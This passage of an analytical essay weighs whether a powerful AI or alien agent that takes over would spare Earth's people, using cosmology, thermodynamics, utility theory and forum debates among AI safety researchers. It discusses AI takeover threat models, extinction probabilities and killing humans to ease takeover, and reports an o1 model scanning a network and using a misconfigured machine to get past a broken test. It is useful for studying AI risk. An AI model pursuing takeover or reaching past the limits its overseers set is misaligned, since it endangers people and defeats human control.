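These are tiny shares of an enormous total. The reachable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so the agent loses thousands of them if it is delayed by one second. Sending the Earth its usual sunlight takes less than a billionth of the light of one star. If sparing the planet slows the agent down at all, it will almost certainly lose more from the delay than from everything else combined.

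Ord bases his numbers on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and he notes that some evidence casts doubt on it. If the expansion does not keep accelerating, these limits might not hold, and the agent would have less reason to hurry.

The sunlight lost by sparing the planet would barely slow the agent down. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would launch probes at every galaxy that a probe can reach at 80% of the speed of light, even if the swarm wastes two thirds of the light and the launchers waste half of the rest. Letting the Earth's share of sunlight through would add about 10 microseconds, and a plain hole in the swarm would add 0.3 seconds. These figures assume that each probe delivers a 30-gram self-copying machine. If the machine has to weigh 500 tonnes, Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit,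 the launches take 11,400 years and a plain hole adds about two months.

Sparing the planet is more likely to cause a longer delay if the agent does not yet have a swarm, especially if it is an AI that starts out on the planet. Its first factories and computers are there, and it could cool them by boiling off the oceans. Heating and boiling away all the Earth's seawater would absorb roughly 4 × 10²⁷ joules. The Sun emits that much energy in about ten seconds, so the oceans are of little use as coolant to an agent with a swarm. But even if a young AI used all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, it would take about 700 years to produce that much heat, so the oceans could cool its machines for a long time. To keep the planet habitable, it would have to release its heat more slowly or move its industry into space sooner.

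Exponential growth limits the delay caused by starting with less machinery. In the Mercury project, the collector area doubles about every seven months on average. If sparing the Earth meant starting with half as much machinery, the agent would finish about seven months late, and if it meant starting with a tenth as much, a little under two years late. An agent whose industry grew faster would lose less time. The agent in our case comes from elsewhere and can start on an uninhabited planet, so sparing the inhabited one might hardly delay it.

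### Two estimates, and what they buy

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping humans alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that an AI that preserved the Earth would give up probably less than 10⁻⁹ of the resources it could eventually get. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had earlier made a similar guess in reply to Soares. He thought an AI might gain between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹² of its resources by killing humans, mostly because it could then industrialize without having to protect their habitat. He guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and thought that people who expect AI to advance very suddenly should say hours or days.

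At Ord's rate, losing 10⁻⁹ of the reachable universe takes five and a half years and losing 10⁻¹² takes two days. Both estimates therefore leave a good deal of room for error, since the delay could be several times longer than Greenblatt's upper guess and the loss would still be less than a billionth. But the estimates of the delay are much less reliable than the conversion from time to resources, because neither is based on a model of the industry involved, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort".

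It also applies only to a patient agent without rivals. If an agent discounts the future by 5% a year, it loses about 0.4% of what it values by delaying a month, hundreds of millions of times more than Ord's rate implies. The stakes may be much higher in a race. Sandberg (2018) found in *Space races* that if rivals can see what each other is doing, the group with more resources can shut the other out completely.

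A patient agent may want to wait anyway. Ord observes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion, or raised the chance of surviving until launch by that much. If the agent is already spending a few years testing its probes, looking after the planet during those years adds no further delay.

How much the agent gives up also depends on how much of the planet it wants to keep. Greenblatt ranks three arrangements by cost:

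1. The most expensive is to keep the Earth intact, with its climate and ecosystems.
2. It is cheaper to keep people's bodies alive in a shelter while the agent boils the oceans and uses up the rest of the biosphere.
3. The cheapest is to keep the people only as uploads, which are minds that run on computers after being scanned from brains. Greenblatt thinks this might cost about 10⁻¹² of the agent's resources or less, and how the agent would record the minds is a separate problem.

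Uploading is absorption rather than sparing, and Greenblatt counts it as death if the person would object to it on reflection. The ranking should worry anyone who is reassured by how few resources it would take to preserve the Earth. An agent that only wants the people to survive in some form has a reason to pick the third arrangement, or the second if it wants them in their bodies. It would spend the extra resources on forests and oceans only if it also cared about those, or about what the people would choose for themselves.

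### Energy as computation

Many of the goals that people imagine for such an agent, such as calculating digits of pi or running large numbers of happy minds, come down to computation. Physics sets a lowest price for part of this work. The Landauer limit is the least energy needed to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature at which the computer gets rid of its heat. At room temperature, or about 300 kelvin, one erasure takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

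The Sun's whole output could therefore power at most 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second at room temperature. The 800 gigawatts that feed 8 billion people could power 2.8 × 10³², or about 3.5 × 10²² per person. Both numbers would be 100 times larger at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of the background radiation that fills space today. The people's share of the total is still 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, because the limit converts both amounts of power to erasures at the same rate.

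Running everything at 3 kelvin would also be hard. A swarm would need a radius of about a quarter of a light-year to radiate away the Sun's whole output at that temperature, even ignoring the heat it receives from the cosmic microwave background.

The limit applies only to erasing bits. A *reversible* computer keeps enough of its intermediate results to run its steps backwards, so in principle it can avoid most erasures. Sandberg and colleagues argue that even the best computer would have to erase some bits, because it needs blank memory and has to correct errors. An agent with reversible computers would get far more computation out of each joule, but it would still run out of energy eventually.

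### Would the agent wait for a colder universe?

Landauer's formula gives the agent a possible reason to wait, because each erasure takes less energy at lower temperatures and the background radiation cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the temperature will reach a floor of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. A joule will then allow around 10³⁰ times as many erasures as today. The Earth's mass-energy alone could support more computation then than the mass-energy of the entire observable universe could now.

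They proposed this to answer the Fermi question of why we see no aliens. Under their *aestivation hypothesis* (aestivation is summer dormancy in animals), early civilizations expanded quickly, secured the matter they wanted, and have been mostly dormant since.

If Sandberg and colleagues are right, the agent has a strong reason to take control of the planet's matter early but almost no reason to use it soon. It could let the people live there in the meantime. Feeding 8 billion people for the whole 1.4 trillion years would take 3.5 × 10³¹ joules, less than a ten-billionth of their planet's mass-energy. But the agent might not leave them free. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a dormant civilization can keep control of its territory, and they say it would have to limit the technology of any young civilization inside it or eventually bring that civilization into its own system. Once the universe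 was cold enough, the agent would also want to use the planet's matter.

*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) disputes the thermodynamics. It argues that erasing bits uses up *negentropy*, the difference between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could become with the same energy. Erasing one bit of information takes one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the sky.

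Suppose the agent has a hot rock and a cold rock. It can run an engine on the heat that flows between them, use the engine to erase bits, and put the resulting disorder into the colder rock. It can go on until the rocks are equally warm. If S is the disorder the rocks have at the start and S_max is what they have at the end, the number of bits the agent can erase is

N = (S_max − S) / ln 2.

The temperature of the background radiation does not appear in this formula, so the agent gains nothing by waiting for the background to cool. Sandberg and colleagues got their result by assuming that the disorder has to go into the background radiation, but today's universe is full of things at different temperatures that could take it instead. By this argument, the agent has a reason to wait only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it.

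Bennett and colleagues checked their summary of the original argument with Sandberg, who agreed it was fair. Their rebuttal seems right about a universe like ours, where most of the useful differences are still unexploited. But they warn that a more realistic model of the cosmos might undermine both sides' conclusions about the far future.

Under the rebuttal, the planet loses its trillion-year reprieve, and the agent has a new reason to want matter that looks useless. Once the agent has used up its hot and cold rocks, it can build large insulated containers out of inert matter, trap some background radiation inside, and later exploit the difference between that radiation and whatever has since become warmer or colder. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is an additional incentive to control as much of it as possible, including the parts with no energy left. An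 inhabited planet is therefore worth something to such an agent even if it has no energy to extract.

The agent could still wait to take the planet. Bennett and colleagues also point out that computers waste less when they run slowly, so an agent short of negentropy would spread its work over a long time. It could leave one planet until late in the process and lose little except the light and heat the planet radiates into space in the meantime. Both sides of the dispute give the agent reasons to control the planet's matter, but neither shows that it has to use that matter while people are living there.

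### A small share of a fortune

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the agent might still refuse to give up so little. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman who had about $170 billion, for $77.18, which is the same fraction of his fortune as the Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault would say no, even though he could easily afford it.

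Yudkowsky stresses that he uses the analogy only to answer the argument that superintelligences will spare the Earth because the Solar System is large. He doesn't claim that Arnault has never done anyone any good, and Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one. The argument wouldn't work even if Arnault gave money away at random, because he would run out after 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are many more than 2.2 billion things he could spend $77 on.

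He is right about an indifferent agent, for the same reason that abundance elsewhere made no difference in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. But $77 is a poor estimate of the price because it counts only the light of one star and leaves out both the delay and the rest of the agent's fortune, which may include billions of galaxies. As a share of everything the agent could reach, a month's delay would cost Arnault about $2.50 and a year's delay about $31. On Greenblatt's estimates, he would pay less than $170 to keep the Earth intact and about 17 cents to keep everyone as uploads. He might spend 17 cents if he had even a faint wish to have people around, but without that wish he would have no reason to.

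## How the agent's goals change the answer

Sparing the planet uses so few of the agent's resources that small differences in what the agent wants can decide whether doing so is worthwhile. Suppose the agent must give up one billionth of the resources it could ever control to leave the planet intact, which is the top of Greenblatt's range, and ignore the resources it would need to take the planet. How much would the agent have to care about the people there to spare them?

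### An agent that always wants more

The simplest expansionist agent has a utility that is linear in resources, so two galaxies are worth exactly twice as much to it as one. Call the value of everything it could get 1. Sparing the planet then costs it 10⁻⁹. If it is indifferent to the people, it gets nothing in return and takes the planet. If it has a final preference for their survival, with a weight of p on the same scale, it spares the planet when

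p > 10⁻⁹.

A weight of two billionths is enough. At half a billionth the agent takes the planet, though it might still pay the 10⁻¹² that it costs to keep the people as uploads, if uploads satisfy its preference. (This is Theorem 3 again, with p as Δ and a very small gain from taking the planet.)

An agent whose utility is linear in resources may care about people and still be unwilling to give up a billionth of the resources it could reach to spare them. A reader of Redwood Research's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. Killing 8 billion people would reduce its utility as much as losing 8 million stars, so the reader expected it to slow down its industry rather than kill everyone. But the reachable universe contains something like 10²² stars, and at Ord's rate the AI loses about 57,000 of them every second.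 It would therefore accept a delay of only a little over two minutes to keep everyone alive, which is too short for people to get to a shelter.

Another commenter on the notes objected more generally that caring slightly about something need not mean giving it a small share of your resources. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you just buy peaches rather than setting aside 1% of your pantry for apples. A billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies, and a linear agent will choose the planet only if it prefers it to those 20 galaxies.

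Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He would call concern that doesn't grow with wealth a slight preference. He thinks slight caring is fairly natural because people have it. Even quite utilitarian people, he says, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. This makes his argument consistent, but it requires agents whose concern for others grows with their wealth, and a linear agent's concern doesn't.

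An agent that is only slightly kind might still spare a planet if its motives bargain with each other instead of adding up to a single total. Christiano suggests thinking of an agent as an economy of subagents and asking what fraction of them are kind. If one part in a billion is kind and controls a billionth of the resources, it can use them all to preserve the planet. If the agent instead adds everything into one sum, the motive to acquire more galaxies always outweighs the kind one. We don't know which way a powerful agent would combine its motives.

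### Diminishing returns and ceilings

The other way is for extra resources to matter less as the agent gets richer. Suppose an agent's utility is the natural logarithm of the number of stars it controls, and with one star it would give up at most 1% of that star's output to spare the planet. Sparing the planet is then worth about 0.01 units of utility to it. If it has 10²² stars and must give up a billionth of them, or ten trillion stars, to spare the planet, it loses only 10⁻⁹ units, which is a ten-millionth of what sparing the planet is worth to it. A linear agent with the same limit at one star would still give up at most a hundredth of a star, so it would not spare the planet.

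Diminishing returns do nothing for the planet if the agent is indifferent to it. A loss of 10⁻⁹ units is still a loss.

Utility can also have a ceiling. Suppose it follows

U = 1 − e^(−R/R₀),

where R is the agent's resources and R₀ sets how quickly it fills up. If the agent can get 20 times R₀, then losing a billionth of its resources costs it only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a preference 25 million times weaker than the linear agent's would save the planet. An agent that could actually reach its ceiling, and be certain that it had, would gain nothing from the planet. It would then leave the planet alone even if it were indifferent, because taking it would use some effort.

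The difficulty is being certain that the goal has been met, as it was for the theorem prover with one conjecture. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong imagines an agent whose utility is bounded in paperclips and which starts obsessively counting the ones it already has.

### Agents that settle for enough

Armstrong contrasts that agent with a *satisficer*, which only needs its expected utility to reach some target. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is 9, it can stop once it is 90% sure it has made 10.

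A satisficer at the star might be satisfied with half of the star's light. It could then easily leave the people their share, but satisficing doesn't require it to. It can meet its target with or without a gap in its swarm that lets light reach the planet. If it is indifferent to the people, it has no reason to prefer either design and may build the first one that works. That design probably won't have a gap, because keeping one pointed at the planet takes deliberate engineering.

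A satisficer may not stay a satisficer, which is the further worry in Armstrong's title. Yudkowsky makes the same claim in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. A satisficer that wants nine paperclips could write a program that makes as many as possible, since this meets the target and may be less work than figuring out how to stop at nine. Yudkowsky compares the satisficer to a very lazy person who can build genies that aren't lazy. The planet would then have to deal with the program, even if the satisficer itself were content with nine paperclips.

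This argument shows that a satisficer would accept building a maximizer, but it would also accept building a modest paperclip machine, so "want" in Armstrong's title overstates the result. The worry is stronger over a long period, because a satisficer that keeps rewriting itself has many chances to become a maximizer, and a maximizer has no reason to change back.

Commenters on Armstrong's post replied that a better-designed satisficer would have something to lose by building a maximizer. An agent that cares only about the probability that at least ten paperclips exist would choose 20 paperclips for certain over a 90% chance of an astronomical number. A paperclip maximizer would take the gamble, so building one would cut the agent's chance of success from 100% to 90%. Armstrong answered this sort of proposal by pointing out, correctly, that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded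 utility function. It might well build a machine to gather resources. But once its chance of success is within 10⁻¹² of certainty, the rest of the universe can't be worth more than 10⁻¹² to it, so any stronger concern for the people will protect them.

A satisficer could also weigh the downsides of its actions, and stop when a little more success isn't worth them. This helps if it counts everything its creations use up and destroy, because building the genie then looks terrible. But the genie is its easiest option if it counts only its own effort.

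Yudkowsky has two more reasons to expect agents to keep acquiring resources. First, he thinks a utility function that ranges over the whole world is simpler than one with extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort. If training gives an AI a hundred different wants, probably at least one of them can always use a little more energy, and one is enough reason to build a Dyson swarm. Second, if a company built an AI that was content to live in the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Something similar holds for aliens, since the contented ones stay at home and Earth never meets them.

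Yudkowsky's evidence in 2024 was the behavior of an early version of OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI gave it a security exercise in which it had to break into a program and read hidden text, but a bug in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found that the machine running the test was misconfigured, and used that machine to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky argues that training on hard problems teaches a model to notice errors, back up and try another way, and that a model that solved such problems but gave up when the test was broken would have to be more complex.

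This is evidence that an AI system can pursue a task well past the limits its developers had in mind, but not that it wants unlimited resources. o1 was trying to get one piece of text, and the exercise ended when it succeeded. Stockfish, the chess program Yudkowsky uses as an example of tenacity, plays hard to win but plans nothing beyond checkmate. A persistent system would have reason to build a Dyson swarm only if more resources kept serving its goal, and the test doesn't show whether o1 had a goal like that. Yudkowsky fairly replies that this shouldn't reassure us, because an unambitious friend has never been offered the universe, so his lack of interest in it doesn't tell us much either.

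### Impatience

An agent that discounts the future places less value on later benefits. Greenblatt warns that very small motives to spare people may not save them if a month's delay reduces the value the agent gets by much more than one part in a million. If the reduction is exactly one part in a million, the weight the agent must put on people to spare them rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶.

Even slight impatience is enough to produce this result. An agent that discounts the future by one part in a million per month, or about 0.0012% a year, is very patient by human standards. It would still give half weight to something 58,000 years away. An agent that discounts at 5% a year would have to care roughly four million times as much as the patient agent.

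Greenblatt adds that impatience also makes an AI less likely to take over, because much of what it would gain loses its value by the time it wins, which makes a deal with humans now more attractive. This applies even more strongly to an agent that comes from another star. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, whatever it gains after a century of travel is worth less than 1% of what it would be worth today, so it would have had little reason to set out. Impatience is therefore mainly a problem with an AI that starts out on the inhabited planet, where sparing people is also most likely to delay it.

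### Hostility

A hostile agent has a final preference against the people, so G is negative. An indifferent agent would usually take the planet anyway, so hostility changes the decision mainly when extraction alone wouldn't be worth the effort, for instance because the agent has reached its ceiling. Hostility can also lead to outcomes worse than extraction, since an agent that wants people to suffer has a reason to keep them alive.

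Even a very weak desire for people to die could lead an agent to kill them. Commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggested that an AI might dislike humans, or want the Earth specifically for a giant data center. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes added other small motives that would be fatal if the agent acted on them, such as wanting to make the Earth beautiful or fill it with law-abiding citizens. Greenblatt replied that an agent can do something strange with the Earth and still keep the people alive somewhere else using very few resources.

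He thinks active motives to kill people are unlikely but possible, because humans feature so heavily in AI training that a system might end up with odd preferences about them. He expects that an AI, on reflection, would probably endorse something less specific than a preference about the humans who happen to be alive. He estimates an 8% chance that such motives kill a large share of humanity and a 4% chance that they kill everyone. An alien agent that has never met humans is less likely to have either a grudge against them or a fondness for them.

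### How common is slight kindness?

In Christiano's narrow sense, an agent is kind if it devotes some share of its resources to helping existing weak agents get what they want. He argues that it would be strange to be confident that an AI lacks even a trivial amount of this kindness, which is all he asks for.

His first premise is that humans have this kindness. He estimates that humanity would give far more than a millionth of its resources to protect the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. A trillionth would be only about $100 a year for the whole world, and people spend more than that on fictional characters and on gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Humans are also the only intelligent species we have observed, so anyone who expects AI systems to be a million times less kind than humans needs a reason.

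His second premise is that real preferences are messy, and a mind with many unrelated motives has many chances to include a kind one. This is true, but how much it helps depends on the odds for each motive. If a mind has n independent motives and each has probability q of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With 100 motives, the chance is 63% if q is 1%, but only 0.01% if q is one in a million. A messy mix of motives therefore doesn't make a kind one likely if kindness is extremely rare, and the real disagreement is over how rare it is. Yudkowsky also starts from a mind with a hundred wants, and concludes that one of them is probably insatiable. Both arguments could be right. The agent would then have one motive to take everything and another to leave the planet alone, and the outcome would depend on whether its motives bargain or add up.

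The third premise is that nothing would remove such a weak motive. An agent that gives away a billionth of its resources is hardly at a disadvantage, so there is little selection against the motive. This is much less clear when agents are in a close race.

Yudkowsky's main reply, as Christiano reports it, is that human kindness came from a combination of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favors, weren't intelligent enough to keep exact accounts of favors and kinship, used empathy to predict each other, and had religion. Aliens might have become kind in another way. Christiano interprets Yudkowsky as giving aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind, and AI systems trained by current methods roughly no chance.

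Christiano thinks the list counts against the conclusion. If ten separate accidents each made humans a bit kinder, other minds will have had their own accidents, and a sum of many small influences tends to vary less than a single large one. Obvious candidates for AI systems include learning to imitate people, who are often kind, and being rewarded by their developers for kindness to humans. He also rejects the charge that he singled out kindness because humans happened to develop it. Any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether it will be kind, whereas it would be suspicious to notice that humans like art and conclude that AI will too.

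He did find one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very bright, and it has had little time to change them since. AI developers, by contrast, keep training their systems as the systems get smarter. If kindness is a serious disadvantage in that training, a clever system will eventually lose it.

Yudkowsky and Soares later answered this line of thought in If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters." They argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't thereby 95% nice, because there are many reasons for acting nicely and most don't lead to anyone getting a share of the future. That is a good reason not to infer an AI's values from its behavior, but it doesn't justify putting the chance of slight kindness near zero. Christiano is more convincing on that narrower point. Although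 a single example is weak evidence, the claim that such kindness is extremely rare rests on guesses about minds in general.

Human behavior also weakens the optimistic case, since people spend some money on animal welfare but far more on eating animals. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* replies that farmed animals suffer as a side effect of being useful to humans, and that a mature superintelligence would have no such use for people. It instead compares humanity to a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which humans probably wouldn't let die out if saving it were completely safe and took almost no resources. The essay predicts that AI systems with roughly that much concern for humanity would keep it alive and comfortable, but would keep nearly all of the reachable universe for themselves.

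### Kind to whom?

Soares grants that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, those people might well have an enjoyable future. But he doubts that an AI would do it in precisely the right way. It could grant wishes, which only the most careful people would survive. It could satisfy what people want now, or what they would want after long reflection. It would also have to decide what to do with a baby. Soares thinks there are very many ways to care about the preferences of the weak, and that most of them, pushed to an extreme, don't keep the original people around.

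His stronger objection is that an agent may not spend even a millionth of its resources on a thing it likes if there is something similar that it likes better. Humans who set out to preserve the environment, for example, might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals and adjust the scenery to their taste. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way would end up with an optimized facsimile of humanity.

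This is worse than it looks, because the more an agent cares about there being people at the star, the more it gains by replacing the ones already there. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it puts a weight of 10⁻⁶ on the star having people, a thousand times what the linear agent needed, and that by its standards the actual inhabitants are 60% as good as the best people it could design. Sparing them is worth 6 × 10⁻⁷, minus the 10⁻⁹ it gives up by doing so. Replacing them is worth 10⁻⁶, minus the value of the resources used to build the replacements. Unless the replacements take a lot of resources to build, the agent replaces the inhabitants, as happened in the Bit Universe at w = 2. An agent that valued a second population as much as the first could keep the originals and build the improved version elsewhere. Soares considered a similar arrangement, in which humans with power over aliens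 copy their civilization and treat the two copies differently, but he was skeptical that we would bother.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this debate took place, expects the concept of kindness to stop making sense to an agent as it gets smarter. People once cared what the sky gods wanted. Their descendants stopped caring because they no longer thought "gods" was a good description of anything, not because they chose to be cruel. A superintelligence might likewise conclude that "existing weak agents with preferences" isn't a good description of anything. Habryka suspects that, on reflection, he might not give special weight to those alive now either.

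Christiano thinks this makes ordinary decency sound much harder than it is. If you are trying to help some creatures and they hate what you propose, you try something else. You don't need a complete theory of what they would want after ideal reflection to notice that they don't want you to kill them. He imagines members of the weaker species talking before the humans arrive. One says the humans gain almost nothing from murder and seem to care a little, so perhaps they will let everyone be. Another says the humans will surely remake their society into something as bad as death. Most people would expect the first to be right about us. Greenblatt likewise finds it implausible that most humans, after reflection, would want to kill people who wished to go on living.

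Soares said the exchange was pushing him somewhat towards the view that a random unfriendly AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it prefers, and he thought the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. He still doubted that it would leave people to live as they like. He also worried that humans who met very alien minds would wreck those minds by granting their wishes, because it is easy to give someone power before they have the wisdom to use it.

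The facsimile objection works against an agent that wants there to be people, or wants people to be happy, but not against one that wants to leave alone whoever is already there. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* thought an AI that learned from human culture might well acquire a respect for boundaries that would never lead it to create humans but would stop it from trampling on them, or on octopus people. Improved replacements wouldn't satisfy that motive, because they weren't there first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model can't represent it, since their agent cares only about how things end up. Greenblatt agrees that an agent that cares only about outcomes would have no reason to favor the people who happened to be using the matter when it arrived, but he points out that humans constantly act on other kinds of motives.

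An agent that cares about a group may still not care about its members. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, someone describes what a truly stingy superintelligence could do. It could let all 8 billion people die without uploading them, then restart humanity at a convenient time from genetic data and internet archives, with AI systems acting as the first generation's society.

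### Greenblatt's probabilities

In 2025, Greenblatt tried to estimate how likely misaligned AI systems would be to keep people alive after taking over. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to do so. He puts the chance that such a motive would not be enough at about 20%, because the AI might be impatient, be caught in an industrial race, or never get around to it. He notes that human organizations are very bad at attending to tiny priorities that take few resources but are unrelated to their main business. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also allows a 30% chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which slightly raises the chance that people survive.

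From this he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone and a 25% chance that it kills a large fraction of people. He then adds deaths from hostile motives and from the takeover itself, since killing people may help an AI take control. In total, he estimates about a 25% chance of human extinction and an expected death toll of about 50% of everyone alive, counting as dead anyone an AI rewires into someone else.

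These are one person's judgements, and they have changed. In a comment under Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI that takes over would kill more than 99% of people, and he later lowered this to about 20%. The 85% includes AI systems that spare people as part of a trade with someone else, as well as those that spare them out of kindness. When a commenter asked how much of his estimate came from each, he guessed 60% from trade and 40% from the AI's own preferences. He put the chance that an AI is slightly kind, in the sense his argument requires, at roughly 50%. If kindness were the only possible motive, his method would give about a 40% chance that it exists and is enough.

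The reader who imagined the AI that counts deaths followed Greenblatt's reasoning and shared many of his intuitions. But he or she couldn't go above 10 to 15% for the chance that the AI would care even a little for any reason, and gave only a 1% chance that it would care because of preferences left over from training. Replacing 85% with 12% and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the chance that small motives exist and are enough from about 70% to about 10%.

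## Keeping other minds because they are productive

An agent that doesn't care about people might still keep them alive because their work is useful. People who expect this often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo described in 1817. He argued that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

### Hotdogs and buns

Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both.

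| | Time for 10 hotdogs | Time for 15 buns | Total labor without trade | Total labor with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

If they trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Each ends up with 30 buns and 30 hotdogs, for less work than making them all itself. Making a hotdog takes Freedonia as long as making 2.25 buns, but takes Sylvania only as long as making 1.5. At two buns per hotdog, each therefore gets what it buys for less work than making it.

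Ricardo's argument compares trading with being left alone, but one side could also take the other's land. Suppose trading with Sylvania saves Freedonia one hour of labor, while taking Sylvania's fields would save three. Freedonia does better by taking the fields, even though Ricardo's arithmetic is correct. The arithmetic assumes that both sides keep their land and, as Yudkowsky points out, that everyone's labor continues to exist. He notes that when Europeans reached the Americas, the inhabitants' labor wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land. As a commenter objected in a later debate, colonists did trade heavily with Native Americans for furs and deerskins, and wampum (shell beads) was at times legal currency in Massachusetts, but this trade didn't stop the colonists from taking the land.

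Ricardo's argument also treats the number of workers on each side as fixed. An agent that can build as many workers as it likes is limited instead by matter and energy, which humans also need to live. Some defenders of the argument accept this, and expect comparative advantage to keep humans employed only while AI systems don't compete with them for scarce resources, such as land for crops and electricity for farm machinery.

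### The upkeep condition

Yudkowsky observes that even if eating an Oreo cookie were worth more than $77 to Bernard Arnault, he wouldn't pay $77 for it if he could buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people's work is worth no more to the agent than the fewest resources it could use to get the same work done another way.

Let P be the value of their work, with that ceiling applied, and let D be the cost of dealing with them, which includes giving instructions, checking the results and guarding against trouble. Continued use is then worth P − D, while extraction is worth V − C, as before. V covers everything the agent would leave with the people, so we can split it into two parts:

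- M, their upkeep, meaning the food, fuel and materials they use up;
- L, the value of what the agent could otherwise do with the matter, land and light they occupy.

Continued use beats extraction when P − D ≥ M + L − C, or

P ≥ M + L + D − C.

If taking the planet is easy, C is close to zero, and the people's work has to cover all three of the other terms.

This condition is hard to meet. At the crop efficiency assumed earlier, feeding one person takes about 10 kilowatts of sunlight, so a person would have to produce more than the agent's own machines could with the same 10 kilowatts. If the agent has to leave the whole planet as it is, the figure rises to about 21 megawatts, which is each person's share of the planet's sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if humans could turn a given amount of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence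 could.

Horses met this condition for thousands of years and then stopped. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a horse's hauling is worth $10 a day. Its hay costs $4, its pasture would earn $2 under another crop, and stabling and handling cost $1. The owner keeps the horse because its work is worth more than the $7 total. Then a truck does the same hauling for $5. The horse is as strong as ever, but its work is now worth at most $5, and keeping it still costs $7. It may still have a comparative advantage in something, but that won't cover the cost of keeping it.

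People might be able to lower their own upkeep by engineering smaller bodies or food that takes fewer resources to produce, or, at the extreme, by living as uploads. A commenter worried that everyone would then be under pressure to use these options, and would have to choose between staying human and becoming something that needs less upkeep. So even people who pass the test may have to change a great deal to do it.

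### A better partner from the same atoms

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a capable AI stops trading with you once it can rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner. He adds in a footnote that the replacement could be a drone that doesn't ask for payment, with some fuel for space probes left over. His argument concerns L in the upkeep condition, because he values the matter in a worker at whatever the best thing made from it would produce.

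Soares doesn't argue for his claim that humans are "probably not the optimal trading partners", but it is hard to disagree, since human workers sleep, age and take about twenty years to raise. His focus on atoms is a bit misleading, though. Eight billion people with an average mass of 60 kilograms contain less than a ten-trillionth of the planet's matter, so an agent that wanted better workers could build them out of rock. The land, light and air that people use matter far more, as does any delay caused by protecting people.

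A commenter under Soares's post complained that he had left out people's value for trade and science. Even if keeping people takes only a small share of the agent's resources, their usefulness justifies it only if they do something the agent couldn't get done better with that share. If the share is a billionth, that means about 20 galaxies. Ordinary labor could not meet this standard, but science might, if people can tell the agent something it has no other way to learn.

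### Ants

Grace (2023) thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them, even though they have plenty to offer. She is responding to people who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans, and who often point out that we don't trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, dig tunnels, chase away other insects, and carry glue to cracks that human hands can't reach. We can't get most of these services by force, which would only let us kill the ants and take their dirt.

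She estimates the cost of hiring a million ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million need 2 kilograms of food, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5, since the ants might want more than subsistence. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass. If it strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial) in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. So the ants could clean that floor for about $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States charge around $35 an hour.

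The estimate is rough, and the colony that strips the carcass may not have a million ants in it, but it supports Grace's point that ants could meet the upkeep condition if we could give them instructions. Their problem is D, because we can't explain the job or the payment to them, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. An AI could talk to humans, so she concludes that the comparison with ants fails in the respect that matters most. Even a very limited exchange could be worthwhile. For example, both sides would gain if we could tell ants that we'd spare them if they left the house.

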